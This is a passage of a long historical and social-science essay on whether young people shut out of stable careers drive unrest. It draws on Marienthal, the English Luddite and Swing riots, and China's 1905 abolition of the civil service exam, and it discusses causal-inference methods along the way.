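# Blocked career ladders and social unrest: the historical evidence on young people shut out of stable work

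## What "blocked" means and how its political effects are tested

A career ladder is blocked when people who prepared for a recognised path into stable work find its entry points closed or sharply narrowed. Most of them are young, and they tend to form a cohort that entered the labour market in the same years. Many governments and scholars assume that such cohorts are dangerous. Berman, Callen and colleagues (2009) observed in *Do Working Men Rebel?* that most aid meant to reduce political violence rests on the idea that young men with jobs are less likely to join insurgencies. The evidence for this idea is much weaker than the spending would suggest, partly because researchers have measured several different things and drawn the same conclusion from all of them.

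### Four things a study might measure

Suppose a woman of 24 qualifies as a teacher in a year when the ministry hires no teachers. If she keeps applying and takes no other work, she counts as unemployed, meaning without work, available for it and looking. If she works twenty hours a week in a shop, she counts as employed, but she is underemployed because the job requires less education than she has and offers fewer hours than she wants. If she stops looking, she counts as neither unemployed nor underemployed. In all three cases she cannot get into teaching, which is presumably what she would complain about. She may also reach 30 still living with her parents and behind on the milestones her society expects of young adults, chiefly stable work, a home of their own, marriage and children. Some writers call a long wait of this kind waithood.

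These conditions can occur separately. A young civil servant in an expensive city can hold the post he trained for and still be unable to rent a flat. A ministry can cancel one profession's entrance exam without visibly changing the national unemployment rate. Governments publish that rate regularly, so it is the easiest figure to use in a regression. But even if unemployment does not predict protest, a closed entry route might. We also learn little about the effect of jobs from a finding that high rents turned young voters against a government.

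### Why blocked people might revolt

Two theories predict more unrest, for different reasons. The psychological one is relative deprivation, the gap people feel between what they have and what they believe they are entitled to. Samuel Stouffer and colleagues introduced the concept in 1949 to explain puzzling patterns in how satisfied soldiers were with their position in the army (Walker and Smith, *Fifty Years of Relative Deprivation Research*). The political scientist Ted Robert Gurr built a general theory of revolt on it in his 1970 book *Why Men Rebel*. He defined it as a perceived discrepancy between "value expectations" (the goods and conditions of life to which people believe they are rightfully entitled) and "value capabilities" (those they think they can get and keep), and repeated that definition in *Why Men Rebel Redux* (2011).

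Both parts of the definition are beliefs, so a graduate driving a taxi can be more deprived, in this sense, than a farm labourer on half the income. A government that expands its universities faster than its economy may therefore be creating deprivation. A similar gap is central to Peter Turchin's theory of elite overproduction, in which a society produces more people who aspire to high positions than it has positions for them.

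The concept had fallen out of favour by the 1980s, partly because of devastating reviews, according to Walker and Smith. In 2011, Gurr accepted that how people are organised is the immediate source of political action, and he withdrew his earlier suggestion that those who react violently to injustice are irrational. He also thought the model had treated rebels as the problem and governments as the solution, when governments often create the grievances. He still held that any analysis should begin with people's grievances.

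The economists' theory explains unrest through opportunity cost, which is what a person gives up by protesting or fighting, such as wages. Someone without work gives up less, so the theory doesn't have to assume anger. In a simple version set out by Berman and colleagues, each potential rebel has a threshold wage above which he would rather work than fight. If there are N potential rebels and F(w) is the share whose threshold is below the going wage w, the number of rebels is N(1 − F(w)), which rises as wages fall. With 1,000 potential rebels and a wage that satisfies 900 of them, 100 fight. If the wage falls until it satisfies only 800, 200 fight. A youth bulge, an unusually large share of young people in the adult population, could have the same effect by crowding the labour market.

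Collier and Hoeffler (2004), in *Greed and grievance in civil war*, noted that desertion from the Red and White armies in the Russian civil war was ten times higher in summer than in winter, because the recruits were peasants and had more income to lose at harvest time. Their data on civil wars between 1960 and 1999 were also consistent with the idea that people are more likely to fight when they have less income to give up. Average income per head was $1,645 in the five-year periods in which a war broke out and $4,219 in the peaceful ones. They conceded, though, that low income could just as well be a grievance.

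The two theories make different predictions about education. If entitlement drives revolt, educated people whose expectations have been disappointed should rebel first. If forgone income drives it, they should rebel late, since even a jobless graduate usually has better earnings to look forward to than a jobless labourer. Collier and Hoeffler found that about 30% of boys were in secondary school where wars began, against 44% in peaceful periods. This fits the forgone-income theory, but their data concern wars with at least 1,000 combat deaths a year, which are a different phenomenon from mass student protests in a capital.

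Berman and colleagues tested the opportunity-cost prediction in three countries with active insurgencies, Afghanistan, Iraq and the Philippines, by comparing local unemployment with local violence. Places with more unemployment had fewer attacks on the government and its allies, and unemployment had no significant relationship with attacks that killed civilians. They suggested two reasons. Poverty makes informers cheaper for the army, and the checkpoints and blast walls that stop insurgents also stop trade. They also pointed out that the usual argument assumes rebellion is full-time, low-skilled work and rebel groups are short of recruits. These assumptions don't fit street protests very well, because a march takes only an afternoon and many people with jobs have time to join one.

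### Why they might stay quiet, and the village of Marienthal

The same loss of work can plausibly make people less political. People who see unemployment as a personal failure have a reason to hide it, and so to avoid demonstrations. Losing a job also means losing workmates, union meetings and the money to travel to protests in the capital. Marching does not get them hired, and an arrest may well put employers off.

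The classic evidence comes from Marienthal, a mill village south-east of Vienna. *An unemployed village* (Lazarsfeld, 1932) reports that only eighty of the village's 1,500 people still had work after the textile factory closed. Lazarsfeld and his colleagues ran a clothing collection, a sewing class and medical consultations to get to know households without arriving as reporters. The resulting book, *Marienthal* (Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, 1933), appeared when many on the left expected mass unemployment to radicalise workers.

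They found almost the reverse. Between 1927 and 1931 the local Social Democratic Party lost 33% of its members and the German nationalist athletic club 52%, although both had cut their fees for the unemployed to a token sum. Subscriptions to the party's serious newspaper fell by 60% despite a special rate of four groschen a copy, while those to its lighter sister paper, at ten groschen, fell by only 27%. Library loans halved after the library abolished its borrowing charge. One man's hourly record of his day contains the entry "In the meantime midday comes around." The researchers classed 70% of families as resigned, 7% as broken and 23% as unbroken, meaning they still had plans and kept looking for work.

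Lazarsfeld's 1932 article had put the broken share at 39%. That is close to the 36% the book reports among families local people had singled out as neediest, so the lower figure is almost certainly the better guide to the whole village. In the article's figures, income fell with morale, from an average of 34 schillings a month in unbroken families to 23 in broken ones.

The researchers found young people the hardest group to reach. They offered a sports doctor for the boys and a gym course for the girls, but most of the village's 130 or so adolescents did not come. Only seven of the 37 members of the Young Socialist Workers were unemployed. An essay competition on "How I see my future", with a new pair of trousers as the prize, drew fifteen entries. The five apprentices who entered described specific plans. A tailor's apprentice, for example, meant to take a cutting course and one day open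 his own business. The others wrote in general terms, and one unemployed man of 25 expected capitalism to collapse soon. He had the revolutionary opinions that theorists predicted, but the evidence from the village suggests that nobody around him was organising to act on them.

It is unclear how far this finding applies elsewhere. Most people in Marienthal were mill workers who had lost their jobs, rather than trained applicants who had never been hired. Nearly everyone was in the same position, so there were few prosperous neighbours to resent, which should reduce anger according to Gurr's theory. Lazarsfeld wanted follow-up studies in places where people with and without jobs lived side by side. The calm may also have been temporary. Jahoda and colleagues remarked that it "so curiously contradicts" events in Germany, and they would not predict whether the village's new National Socialist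 branch might end it. *Resiliency or Resignation* (Clavey, 2019) traces the study to a circle of Austrian Marxists who hoped to educate a model working class, and argues that its findings supported a gloomier view, that the unemployed were as likely to turn reactionary as revolutionary. The apathy observed in the spring of 1932 is compatible with either outcome.

### What people do, and whom they blame

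Someone with a blocked career can withdraw from public life, emigrate, vote for outsiders, protest peacefully or turn to violence. Marienthal shows why counting only the last two is a mistake. Sixty people had left since 1930, 47 of them under forty, and the researchers suspected that these were the most energetic. Such emigration makes a place look calmer than its young people feel. The Social Democrats' vote share barely changed, from 80% in 1929 to 79% in 1932, and since voting was compulsory, the high turnout is weak evidence of interest.

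The responses also differ in how many people they require. An election result shifts only when thousands of people change their minds, though none of them risks anything by doing so. A demonstration requires organisers and a crowd. One person can carry out an arson attack, so it is very weak evidence of how a generation feels.

Blame varies as much as action. People usually blame the government, employers, technology, minorities or elites, which may not have caused the problem. One Marienthal father blamed the government and thought it only fair that it should support him. The 25-year-old essayist blamed capitalism. Others turned on their neighbours. Anonymous letters accusing people of working while drawing relief rose from nine in 1928–29 to 28 in 1930–31, and 21 of the 28 were unfounded. Lazarsfeld interpreted this as conflict moving from political parties down to individuals. A theory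 can predict anger without predicting whom people will blame. That probably depends on who visibly blocked their careers, who could unblock them, and which organisers offer an explanation first.

### Reading the statistics

Much of the evidence on these questions compares places and is easy to misread. For example, a large factory might close in a town of 10,000 adults, all of whom are working or looking for work.

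| | Adults before | Protesters before | Adults after | Protesters after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a job | 9,500 | 190 (2%) | 8,500 | 680 (8%) |
| Unemployed | 500 | 10 (2%) | 1,500 | 30 (2%) |
| Total | 10,000 | 200 | 10,000 | 710 |

Unemployment triples and protest rises three and a half times, but 680 of the 710 protesters have jobs, and the unemployed are no more likely to protest than they were before. The closure may well have caused the protests, perhaps because employed people fear that they will lose their jobs next or are angry on behalf of their children. A programme that gave all 1,500 unemployed people work would remove at most thirty protesters, unless it also reassured everyone else.

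The ecological fallacy is inferring how individuals behave from averages for the places they live in. Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950) gave the standard demonstration, using American census data. People born abroad were slightly more likely to be illiterate (a correlation of 0.118), but states with more immigrants tended to have less illiteracy (−0.526). Relative deprivation is especially vulnerable to this problem because it is a theory about feelings that researchers have often tested on whole countries. Gurr's *A Causal Model of Civil Strife* (1968), for example, used data on 114 countries.

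Comparisons of places can still establish that an event caused unrest, and researchers mostly use two designs to make them. The first, difference-in-differences, compares the change over time in places hit hard by an event with the change in places hit less. If towns that lost a factory went from two protests a year to nine, while similar towns that kept theirs went from two to four, the method attributes five of the seven extra protests to the closures. This assumes that protests would have changed by the same amount in both sets of towns without the closures. *Confounding and Regression Adjustment in Difference-in-Differences* (2019) points out that this assumption can't be tested, because nobody can observe what would have happened in the affected towns if their factories had stayed open. Researchers usually check whether protests in the two groups followed similar trends before the closures,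 which supports the assumption but doesn't prove it.

An instrumental variable is an outside factor that shifts the suspected cause but affects the outcome in no other way. For example, if foreign demand for cotton cloth collapses, weaving towns might end up with unemployment four points higher than other towns and two more protests a year. Dividing the extra protests by the extra unemployment gives half a protest a year per point of unemployment. The estimate fails if the slump also emptied town treasuries and closed schools, since that could anger people directly. When the instrument barely shifts the cause, the calculation divides by a number close to zero and the estimate becomes erratic, so a large effect from such a weak instrument deserves suspicion. Lal, Lockhart and colleagues (2023), in *How Much Should We Trust Instrumental Variable Estimates in Political Science?*, re-ran 70 instrumental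 variable designs from leading journals. The instrumental estimate was larger than the ordinary regression estimate in 68 of them and at least five times larger in 24, although researchers usually adopt the method to correct estimates they think are too large.

Four questions make very different episodes comparable, the quiet ones included:

1. What exactly was blocked: work of any kind, a particular entry route, or the home and marriage that were supposed to follow?
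2. Who acted, and were they the blocked people themselves or others alarmed on their behalf?
3. Whom did they blame, judging by what they demanded or attacked?
4. How strong is the evidence that the blockage caused the action, and would the same unrest have come without it?

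## English machine-breakers, 1811–1832

England's machine-breakers are the usual example of people who rioted because technology took their work. In the first of two main waves, from 1811 to 1816, textile workers who claimed to follow a "General Ludd" smashed knitting frames, shearing frames and power looms in the Midlands and the north. In the second, the Swing riots of 1830 to 1832, farm workers, mainly in the south and east, wrecked threshing machines and set fire to barns. Hardly any of these people could vote, and voting is the response that modern studies of automation most often measure. Only the Luddites had a career ladder to defend, and most of them were already established in their trades.

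### The apprenticeship dispute

A boy who wanted a skilled trade traditionally served a master for seven years for little or no pay. He then became a journeyman, who could earn a skilled man's wage and might one day become a master. History Today's *Yorkshire's Luddites* traces skilled workers' claims to protection back at least to the Statute of Artificers of 1563. The seven years were worth serving because requiring an apprenticeship kept other people out of the trade, which held up wages for those in it.

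Hosiers, the merchants who ran the stocking trade, got round the rule by hiring "colts", workers who had not completed the seven years. Binfield (2004), who edited the Luddites' writings, lists colts as one of two grievances behind the first attacks in Nottinghamshire. The other was the wide knitting frame, which produced sheets of material that workers cut up and sewed into cheap stockings.

By 1811, the complaint about too many apprentices was about a century old. Around 1710, London journeymen broke about 100 frames in a dispute over the number of apprentices, and beat the apprentices as well as the masters, according to a passage reproduced in *William Felkin Reports that Luddism Began with the Destruction of Stocking Frames*. In the 1770s, Nottingham's stockingmakers formed an association against the influx of apprenticed boys and girls and unqualified men. Griffin recounts in *Luddism,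 Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots* that when Parliament rejected their bill, they destroyed some 300 frames belonging to Samuel Need, a hosier who had given evidence against them. These disputes were almost the reverse of a blocked career ladder, because the journeymen objected that employers were letting too many people into the trade, many of them children.

Parliament took the employers' side. In 1809 it repealed the law against hiring unapprenticed workers in the woollen trades, despite a campaign by a Gloucestershire weavers' society with 3,000 members. In 1814 it repealed the apprenticeship rules of the 1563 statute. The second repeal cannot have caused the Luddite attacks, which had begun three years earlier.

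Entry to the trade was one of several demands in the knitters' revolt. In February 1811, knitters broke into workshops at Arnold, a village near Nottingham, and removed wires without which the frames could not run. They left the wires in churches and, according to Griffin, set terms for returning them: fair piece rates, the employment of apprenticed men, an end to cut-up stockings, and payment in cash instead of goods. The hosiers refused, and on 11 March knitters destroyed about sixty frames. Two weeks later, a public meeting resolved to restore the old piece rates. This calmed most of the knitters for some months, which suggests that they cared more about pay than about entry to the trade.

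The choice of targets also fits this. When men attacked a hosier's house at Bulwell that November, they destroyed every wide frame and left the standard ones alone. Later they also broke standard frames whose owners paid reduced wages or employed women.

Binfield thinks wartime trade restrictions and food prices threatened workers more than machines did. The restrictions had cut off foreign markets, and food was taking a larger share of shrinking wages. He attributes the end of the movement to spies and soldiers, cheaper food, the lifting of the trade restrictions, and some concessions on wages and the use of machines. Frame-breaking returned in 1814 and 1816, but only locally.

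The explanations based on entry to the trade and on wages overlap, since hosiers hired colts because they could pay them less. A man who had served a seven-year apprenticeship was losing the return on it, even though the law entitled him to that return, which is close to a textbook case of relative deprivation. But colts had been a grievance for a hundred years, and the timing of the attacks follows trade conditions, pay and bread prices much more closely than it follows apprenticeship law.

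Yorkshire's croppers had a stronger case against the machine itself. They trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with hand shears weighing forty or fifty pounds. The shearing frame allowed much less skilled people to do the job, which threatened everyone in the trade, including those still learning it. The croppers' campaign was also the most violent. Early in 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, and that April the croppers attacked mills, raided houses for arms and murdered a mill owner, William Horsfall.

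### The Swing riots

Labourers threshed grain by hand, beating it out of its husks with a flail. This work filled the winter, when farms needed few workers for anything else. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, quote an estimate that it supplied up to half of a labourer's winter income. A horse-driven threshing machine raised output per worker about fivefold, and a water-driven one about tenfold. Farmers also put women and children to work feeding the machines, at lower wages. The machines took away winter work, but they did not block young workers' entry to a career, because a labourer of forty did much the same work as one of twenty.

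The first attack took place on 24 August 1830 near Elham in Kent. About twenty men had warned local farmers to stop using their machines, and they targeted those who ignored the warning. The magistrates, who feared reprisals, gave the culprits four days in gaol. Labourers elsewhere took this as vindication, and the protests spread. More than 3,000 incidents eventually took place across 45 counties, including arson, attacks on officials and threatening letters signed "Swing". In the second half of 1830 alone, rioters attacked 514 threshing machines.

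Besides breaking machines, the rioters wanted higher wages and more generous poor relief, the support each parish paid to its own poor. Some drove out the officials who administered it, and rioters in Hampshire wrecked two workhouses. Small farmers in the Weald of Kent and Sussex encouraged the rioters in return for help in forcing the clergy to reduce tithes.

Griffin argues that few episodes of machine-breaking were responses to new technology. In West Sussex, for example, the attacks came nearly forty years after the county's first threshing machine arrived. Hundreds of thousands of soldiers had come home after 1815 to a long farming depression, and 1830 brought bad weather, a poor harvest and news of revolution in France. These changes help explain why the riots began when they did, but not why they broke out in some parishes and not in neighbouring ones.

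### Testing whether the machines caused the riots

Caprettini and Voth tried to answer that second question with data on 9,674 parishes. Nobody had counted threshing machines at the time, so they searched 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to 1830 for advertisements that mentioned one, usually because a farm was up for sale or lease. They added the machines listed in official surveys of agriculture. Riots broke out in 13.6% of parishes without a recorded machine and in 26.1% of parishes with one. After allowing for population density, distance from the first riot and other differences, each recorded machine was associated with 0.39 more riots. About three-quarters of these additional riots were incidents other than attacks on threshing machines.

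The article puts winter unemployment at 7.6% where machines had spread and 5.5% elsewhere, but its own summary table gives an average of 12.8% for winter. An earlier version, *Rage Against the Machines* (Voth and Caprettini, 2017, revised 2019), shows that the smaller figures are the number of percentage points by which winter unemployment exceeded summer unemployment. This gap was therefore about two points wider where machines had spread. The figures come from 574 parishes in an official inquiry of 1834, by which time rioters had smashed many of the machines.

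A correlation between machines and riots could understate or overstate the machines' effect. Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they feared their labourers, which would hide part of the effect. Or something else, such as farm size, may have encouraged both machines and riots. To get round both problems, Caprettini and Voth used heavy soil as an instrumental variable.

1. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat. Farmers could thresh oats and barley more cheaply by hand.
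2. Britain's heavy clay soils were poor for wheat, so farmers on them grew less of it and had less use for a machine. A parish entirely on heavy soil had 0.034 fewer recorded machines than one with none. This is a large difference, because the average parish had only 0.062.
3. Parishes on heavy soil also rioted less. The same comparison gives 0.218 fewer riots, against an average of 0.308.
4. If soil affected riots only through machines, the second difference must be the result of the first. Dividing 0.218 by 0.034 gives about 6.4 riots per machine.

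The fourth step depends on an assumption that nobody can prove, but several checks support it. Heavy-soil parishes were similar to others in population density, poor relief, the share of people working in agriculture and the total share of land under cereals. They also had no less unrest before 1830, although this check relies on only 679 incidents in seventy years. The result holds within counties too. Soil type predicts where machines were used reasonably well, with an F-statistic of about 17. Researchers traditionally consider an instrument weak if this figure is below 10.

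The size of the estimate is harder to believe. It is sixteen times the simple estimate, and the studies that Lal and colleagues re-ran give good reason to distrust a gap that large. At 6.4 riots for each of the roughly 600 recorded machines, it would also imply more than 3,800 riots, but the data contain fewer than 3,000.

Unrecorded machines probably explain much of the gap between the two estimates. The data show no threshing machine in 94.7% of parishes. That cannot be right, because rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of those had ever had a newspaper advertisement that mentioned one. If the records included one machine in nine everywhere, soil would have changed the true number of machines by nine times as much as the recorded number. The soil-based estimate would then fall from 6.4 riots per recorded machine to about 0.7 per actual machine. The simple estimate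 would rise to about the same figure, because many of the parishes it counts as machine-free would have had one.

This rough calculation brings the two estimates together, but 0.7 still looks too high. About half of all parishes would have had a machine, and machines would account for every riot in England, even in districts where labourers attacked the workhouse because there were few machines to break.

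Voth and Caprettini offer two further reasons for the gap. Some farmers held back from buying machines for fear of trouble. Also, the soil method measures the effect in parishes that mechanised because of their soil. These parishes grew a lot of wheat and needed many workers in summer, so a machine there put an unusual number of people out of work in winter.

Wheat parishes may have rioted for reasons other than their own machines. Bands of rioters walked from parish to parish, and neighbouring parishes tend to have similar soils, so a wheat parish may have rioted partly because of its neighbours' machines. Wheat growing might also have left more labourers idle in winter even without machines, in which case soil affected riots directly. Voth and Caprettini calculated that this direct effect would have to make up about three-quarters of the total before their result lost statistical significance.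 This is good evidence that machines contributed to the riots, but the size of their contribution remains poorly established, since a direct effect half as large as the total would halve the estimate.

*Rage against the machines*, a 2018 policy brief by Caprettini and Voth, quotes the economic historian Joel Mokyr and two colleagues, who think that accounts of both the Luddites and Swing have greatly exaggerated workers' fear of being replaced. The parish data make this view hard to defend for Swing, but it is more plausible for the Nottinghamshire Luddites, who spared ordinary frames in some of their attacks.

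### Nearby towns and lost commons

The link between machines and riots was much weaker near manufacturing towns. Caprettini and Voth split the parishes in half by distance from the nearest of 15 such towns. Each recorded machine was associated with 0.54 more riots in the farther half and 0.17 more in the nearer half. They suggest that labourers near a growing town could leave instead of rioting. If so, rioting and leaving were two responses to the same loss, and counting riots misses the people who left, as counting protests in Marienthal would have. However, even the nearer half includes places more than 70 kilometres from a manufacturing town, about two days' walk.

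Enclosure, which turned common land into private fields, showed the opposite pattern. A recorded machine was associated with 0.62 more riots in parishes with more enclosure and 0.22 more in the rest. Labourers had often kept a cow or some sheep on the commons, and a family with no animals presumably depended more on the winter's threshing. The soil method is too weak to use on half the parishes at a time, so both comparisons are ordinary correlations, and Caprettini and Voth call them suggestive. Their 2018 brief also reported a weaker link between machines and unrest where poor relief was more generous, but this finding is not in the published article.

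### Repression and the return of the machines

The government sent in troops and set up special courts, which passed 227 death sentences in under a month and carried out five. Across all the affected counties, courts had 19 people executed, sent 505 to Australia and imprisoned 644. In *Swing, Swing Redivivus, or Something After Swing?*, Griffin (2009) used newspapers and official letters for south-eastern England and found that arson continued on a large scale through 1831, although historians had long assumed that the repression crushed the movement. He found about eleven times as many fires as earlier historians had counted. Open machine-breaking almost disappeared, and by the autumn of 1833 protests of any kind were scattered. The repression seems to have ended protests that needed a crowd sooner than those one person could carry out at night.

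The riots may have slowed the spread of farm machinery. Farmers who repaired or replaced their machines often had their property burned, and Griffin reports that in many districts threshing machines did not come back into general use until about 1840. Voth and Caprettini estimate that, among parishes within 35 kilometres of an attack on a threshing machine, a parish at the average distance adopted 42% more threshing and mowing machines between 1832 and 1853 than a parish where an attack had happened. In a wider set of parishes, they estimate that a parish at the average distance, about 32 kilometres, had a third more inventors with patents in the decade after the riots than a parish where an attack had happened.

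These results are weaker than those on the causes of the riots. They don't use the soil method, so other differences between the parishes could explain them. They again rely on newspaper advertisements, and a farmer who feared arson might have kept his machine but stopped mentioning it there. The version published in 2020 leaves them out. Griffin's evidence makes a delay of about ten years believable, but a lasting loss of invention is much more doubtful.

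### The ages of the rioters

Neither wave was a revolt of the young. The evidence for the Luddites is their demands, which sought to protect men who had finished their training from lower-paid newcomers. For Swing there are direct figures, at least for convicted rioters. The Tasmanian Family History Society has traced 455 rioters who arrived in Australia on three ships in 1831. Their average age was 29, and 56% were or had been married. Ordinary convicts on two other ships that year were younger, averaging 26 and 24. An encyclopedia entry, *Captain Swing*, puts the average age of the machine-breakers at 27 to 29.

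Hopgood's *The Swing Riots* describes a smaller group of 22 men from south-west Berkshire. Only one was a teenager, and 16 were married or widowed. Thirteen were tradesmen, including a tailor and a bricklayer, whose work a threshing machine could not do. Judges treated educated tradesmen as more culpable than labourers, so such men may be over-represented among those given heavy sentences.

The figures may also miss some young people, because arsonists worked at night and were hard to catch. Only six of the people transported had been convicted of arson. Two brothers hanged for it in Kent on Christmas Eve 1830 were 20 and 18, according to Age of Revolution's *Captain Swing and the last great rising of agricultural labourers*. But even if many young men set fires, the crowds that broke machines and bargained over wages were mostly adults with families.

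In earlier generations, many country people spent the years between childhood and marriage as live-in farm servants, with a yearly contract and board, and could save for a household of their own. By 1830 most farmers in the south and east had replaced them with labourers hired by the week or the day. This change does not seem to have kept young men from marrying. Englishmen were marrying somewhat earlier than they had a century before, probably because a day labourer had less to gain from waiting, and more than half of the transported rioters had already married. They struggled to support their families through the winter. Griffin thinks that depending on the parish humiliated them as men, especially when women and children were doing the threshing.

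## China after the civil service exam was abolished, 1905–1911

On 2 September 1905, China's government abolished the civil service exam, which dated from 605 and was the main route into the elite. It did so with a single edict, whereas England's skilled trades lost their legal protection over about a century. The last emperor abdicated in February 1912, and historians have long suspected that the two events were connected. *Elite Recruitment and Political Stability* (Bai and Jia, 2016) tests this by examining whether the places that lost most from the abolition produced more revolutionaries.

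### The exam as a career ladder

Bai and Jia (2015), in a draft of the same article, describe three levels of exam. A man first sat a licensing exam in the capital of his prefecture, which usually contained ten to twenty counties. If he passed, he joined the lower gentry. He paid no taxes, and no court could sentence him to a beating. He could also earn a living by managing local affairs, assisting an official or teaching. Every three years he could try the provincial exam, and passing it qualified him for junior government posts. He could then take the national exam, from which the government chose many of its senior officials. Degree holders averaged about 24 years old at the lowest level, 30 at the second and 35 at the top.

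Most candidates never reached the first level. About two million men registered for each round of the licensing exam, and about 30,000 passed. A man who tried ten times would have had roughly a 14% chance of passing if each result were random. There was no limit on age or attempts, so some men kept trying for much of their lives. The exam was open to nearly all men, but preparing for it took years away from paid work. By one estimate, based on a single region, a family needed about an acre and a half of land to support a candidate, and 30–40% of households had that much. Clans sometimes paid for promising boys from poorer homes. According to several historians, 40–60% of successful candidates had no degree-holder among their fathers and grandfathers, although counting uncles and cousins would make the system look less open.

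The government fixed the number of passes in each prefecture. Every county had its own quota, and men from all the counties in a prefecture competed for some extra places. Most of these quotas were 8, 12, 15 or 20. The quotas of 1724 lasted until 1851, when the government began raising them to encourage support against the Taiping rebels, and the revised quotas of 1873 lasted until the exam was abolished. Because the quotas did not follow population, a candidate's chances depended a good deal on where his family came from.

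### The abolition

Critics blamed the exam, which tested knowledge of the Confucian classics, for China's defeats by foreign powers. In January 1904 the government agreed to phase it out over ten years. Then Japan defeated Russia, and Chinese reformers attributed the victory to Japan's modern schools. The Empress Dowager Cixi approved a memorandum ending the exam at every level. Its drafters admitted that the government had too little money and too few teachers to open enough modern schools, and that training a new kind of graduate would take more than ten years. They argued that waiting to abolish the exam would lengthen the delay.

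The edict promised openings to men who already held degrees, including the lowest. But according to Bai and Jia, the 1906 regulations covered only holders of provincial and national degrees. The government now favoured men who had studied abroad, and gave them titles similar to the old ones. Wealthy gentry families could send their sons to Japan, which most commoners could not afford. The historian Luo Zhitian argues in *科举制废除在乡村中的社会后果*, a study of the abolition's effects on the countryside, that the new schools tended to exclude boys from poor families who wanted to study. Villagers also thought little of what the new schools taught, so graduates drifted to the cities.

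*一九○五年前後的科舉廢止、學堂與士紳階層*, a historical article on the exam, the new schools and the gentry, describes the immediate reaction to the exam's abolition as surprisingly calm, even among the gentry. It points out that the campaign against the exam had lasted ten years, so its end was less of a shock than the date of the edict suggests. Liu Dapeng, a village scholar in Shanxi, heard the news within about ten days. By December he was worrying in his diary about students in the provincial capital who were joining new organisations.

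### Comparing prefectures before and after 1905

Bai and Jia collected the membership lists of six revolutionary groups that wanted to overthrow the ruling Qing dynasty, whose emperors came from the Manchu minority. They traced 1,277 people who joined between 1900 and 1906 to their home prefectures. For each of 262 prefectures and each year, they recorded whether anyone from there had joined, and someone had in about 16% of cases.

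Bai and Jia then used difference-in-differences, comparing the change after the abolition in prefectures with high and low quotas per head. In the 2015 draft, one standard deviation more quota per head, or roughly twice as many places for the same population, raised the chance of having a revolutionary after 1905 by 7.7 percentage points, which is 48% of the average. The estimates in Bai and Jia's (2016) *Supplement to “Elite Recruitment and Political Stability”*, which accompanied the published article, imply an increase of between 7 and 8 points after allowing for newspapers and foreign enclaves, so the result changed little between draft and publication.

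In the draft, Bai and Jia also used a Tokyo newspaper's map of early uprisings in 1911. Places with a quota per head one standard deviation higher were about five percentage points more likely to have an uprising, against an average of 16%. The published abstract still reports a link with the uprisings, but this result is weaker than the one on membership because it compares different places at a single moment. In the draft, the link was significant only at the 10% level once Bai and Jia included all their controls.

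The main difficulty is timing. Sun Yat-sen and his allies founded the largest of the six groups, the Revolutionary Alliance, in Tokyo in August 1905, weeks before the abolition. A new organisation might have recruited mostly from high-quota places even if the exam had survived, since these had more educated men. Bai and Jia found that the quarter of 1905 members who joined before the edict of 2 September were no more likely to come from high-quota prefectures, while those who joined afterwards were more likely to. This is useful evidence, but it covers only two months before the edict, when there were few members to compare.

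The abolition probably did increase recruitment from high-quota places, but some of the increase may have come from a new group looking for members. Bai and Jia note in their supplement that recruitment tended to jump whenever a new group appeared, as in 1903. In Guangdong province, where they could follow 92 counties back to 1894, the estimated effect of quotas was 0.15 in 1903, 0.22 in 1905 and 0.18 in 1906, though all three estimates are imprecise. Across China as a whole, the 1903 effect was about a third of the 1905 effect and not statistically significant.

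### The Boxer Rebellion and the small rivers

High-quota prefectures might simply have been more rebellious. To check, Bai and Jia ran a placebo test, which looks for an effect where there should be none. They used the Boxer Rebellion of 1899–1901, a violent movement against foreigners and Christianity that had little to do with the exam. Quotas did not predict where it broke out, so a general tendency to rebel is an unlikely explanation. But most Boxers were landless peasants, so high-quota prefectures could still have had many students who already disliked the dynasty.

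A different worry is that high-quota places had something else, such as political connections, that began to matter more after 1905. Bai and Jia therefore looked for an instrumental variable and chose the number of small rivers in a prefecture, allowing for the total length of its rivers. The supplement illustrates the idea with two prefectures:

| | Qingzhou | Xuzhou |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 3.8 million | 4.0 million |
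| Area | 17,000 km² | 17,000 km² |
| Small rivers | 21 | 18 |
| Counties | 11 | 8 |
| Exam quota | 195 | 167 |
| Quota per million people | 51.3 | 41.8 |

County towns usually grew up on rivers, and a county with many rivers was expensive to administer, so areas with more small rivers tended to have more counties. Because each county received its own quota, these areas also tended to have more exam places per person.

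The instrument is strong, with an F-statistic above 40 in the draft. Small rivers had no significant link with transport, suitability for three major crops, or droughts and floods. But the rivers could still have affected revolution in another way. More counties meant more magistrates, more offices and more towns where people could meet, and these might have mattered more as the dynasty weakened. Bai and Jia's checks do not address this directly.

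The river estimate also changed the most before publication. It was 0.38 in the draft, more than three times the 0.11 from the ordinary comparison. In the supplement it is 0.24 to 0.25, depending on how short a river must be to count as small. A second instrument, based on how prefectures' exam results changed in the decades before quotas existed, gave about 0.24 in the draft. Lal and colleagues found that instrumental estimates usually exceed ordinary ones, which is a reason to prefer the lower figure.

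### Four explanations

Bai and Jia considered four ways the abolition could have produced revolutionaries, if it did. Any good explanation had to involve something that varied with the quotas and changed suddenly in 1905.

Bai and Jia reasoned that if the abolition had revealed that the state was weak, tax revenue would have fallen most in provinces with high quotas, but it did not. Their results also did not change when they accounted for each prefecture's importance to the government.

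Bai and Jia tested whether existing elites rebelled because they lost their status, using the number of men from each prefecture who had passed the national exam or held senior office. These numbers did not explain the pattern of rebellion, perhaps because elite families found it easiest to adapt.

Prefectures with more students in Japan produced more revolutionaries, possibly because modern education spread revolutionary ideas, but this link was as strong before 1905 as after it.

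Bai and Jia therefore favour the remaining explanation, that commoners who had hoped to enter the elite now had less to lose by rebelling. In 1904 the quotas helped predict where newcomers to the political elite came from. By 1907, when the newcomers were men with foreign education, the link was half as strong and no longer statistically significant.

This is a version of the "prospect of upward mobility" argument. Economists originally used it to explain why poor voters may oppose high taxes on the rich, since they hope that they or their children will be rich one day. Bai and Jia apply it to a country without elections. In their model, a commoner joins a revolution if

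pλ[η₁(q) − η₀(q)](w₁ − w₀) ≥ μ + ε

The left-hand side is the benefit of joining, and the right-hand side is the cost, some of it common to everyone (μ) and some personal (ε). Elite status brings extra income of w₁ − w₀. A commoner's chance of gaining that status is η₀ if the dynasty survives and η₁ if the revolution succeeds, and both depend on the local quota per head, q. The benefit also grows with the share of other people who join, p, and with how easily they can organise, λ.

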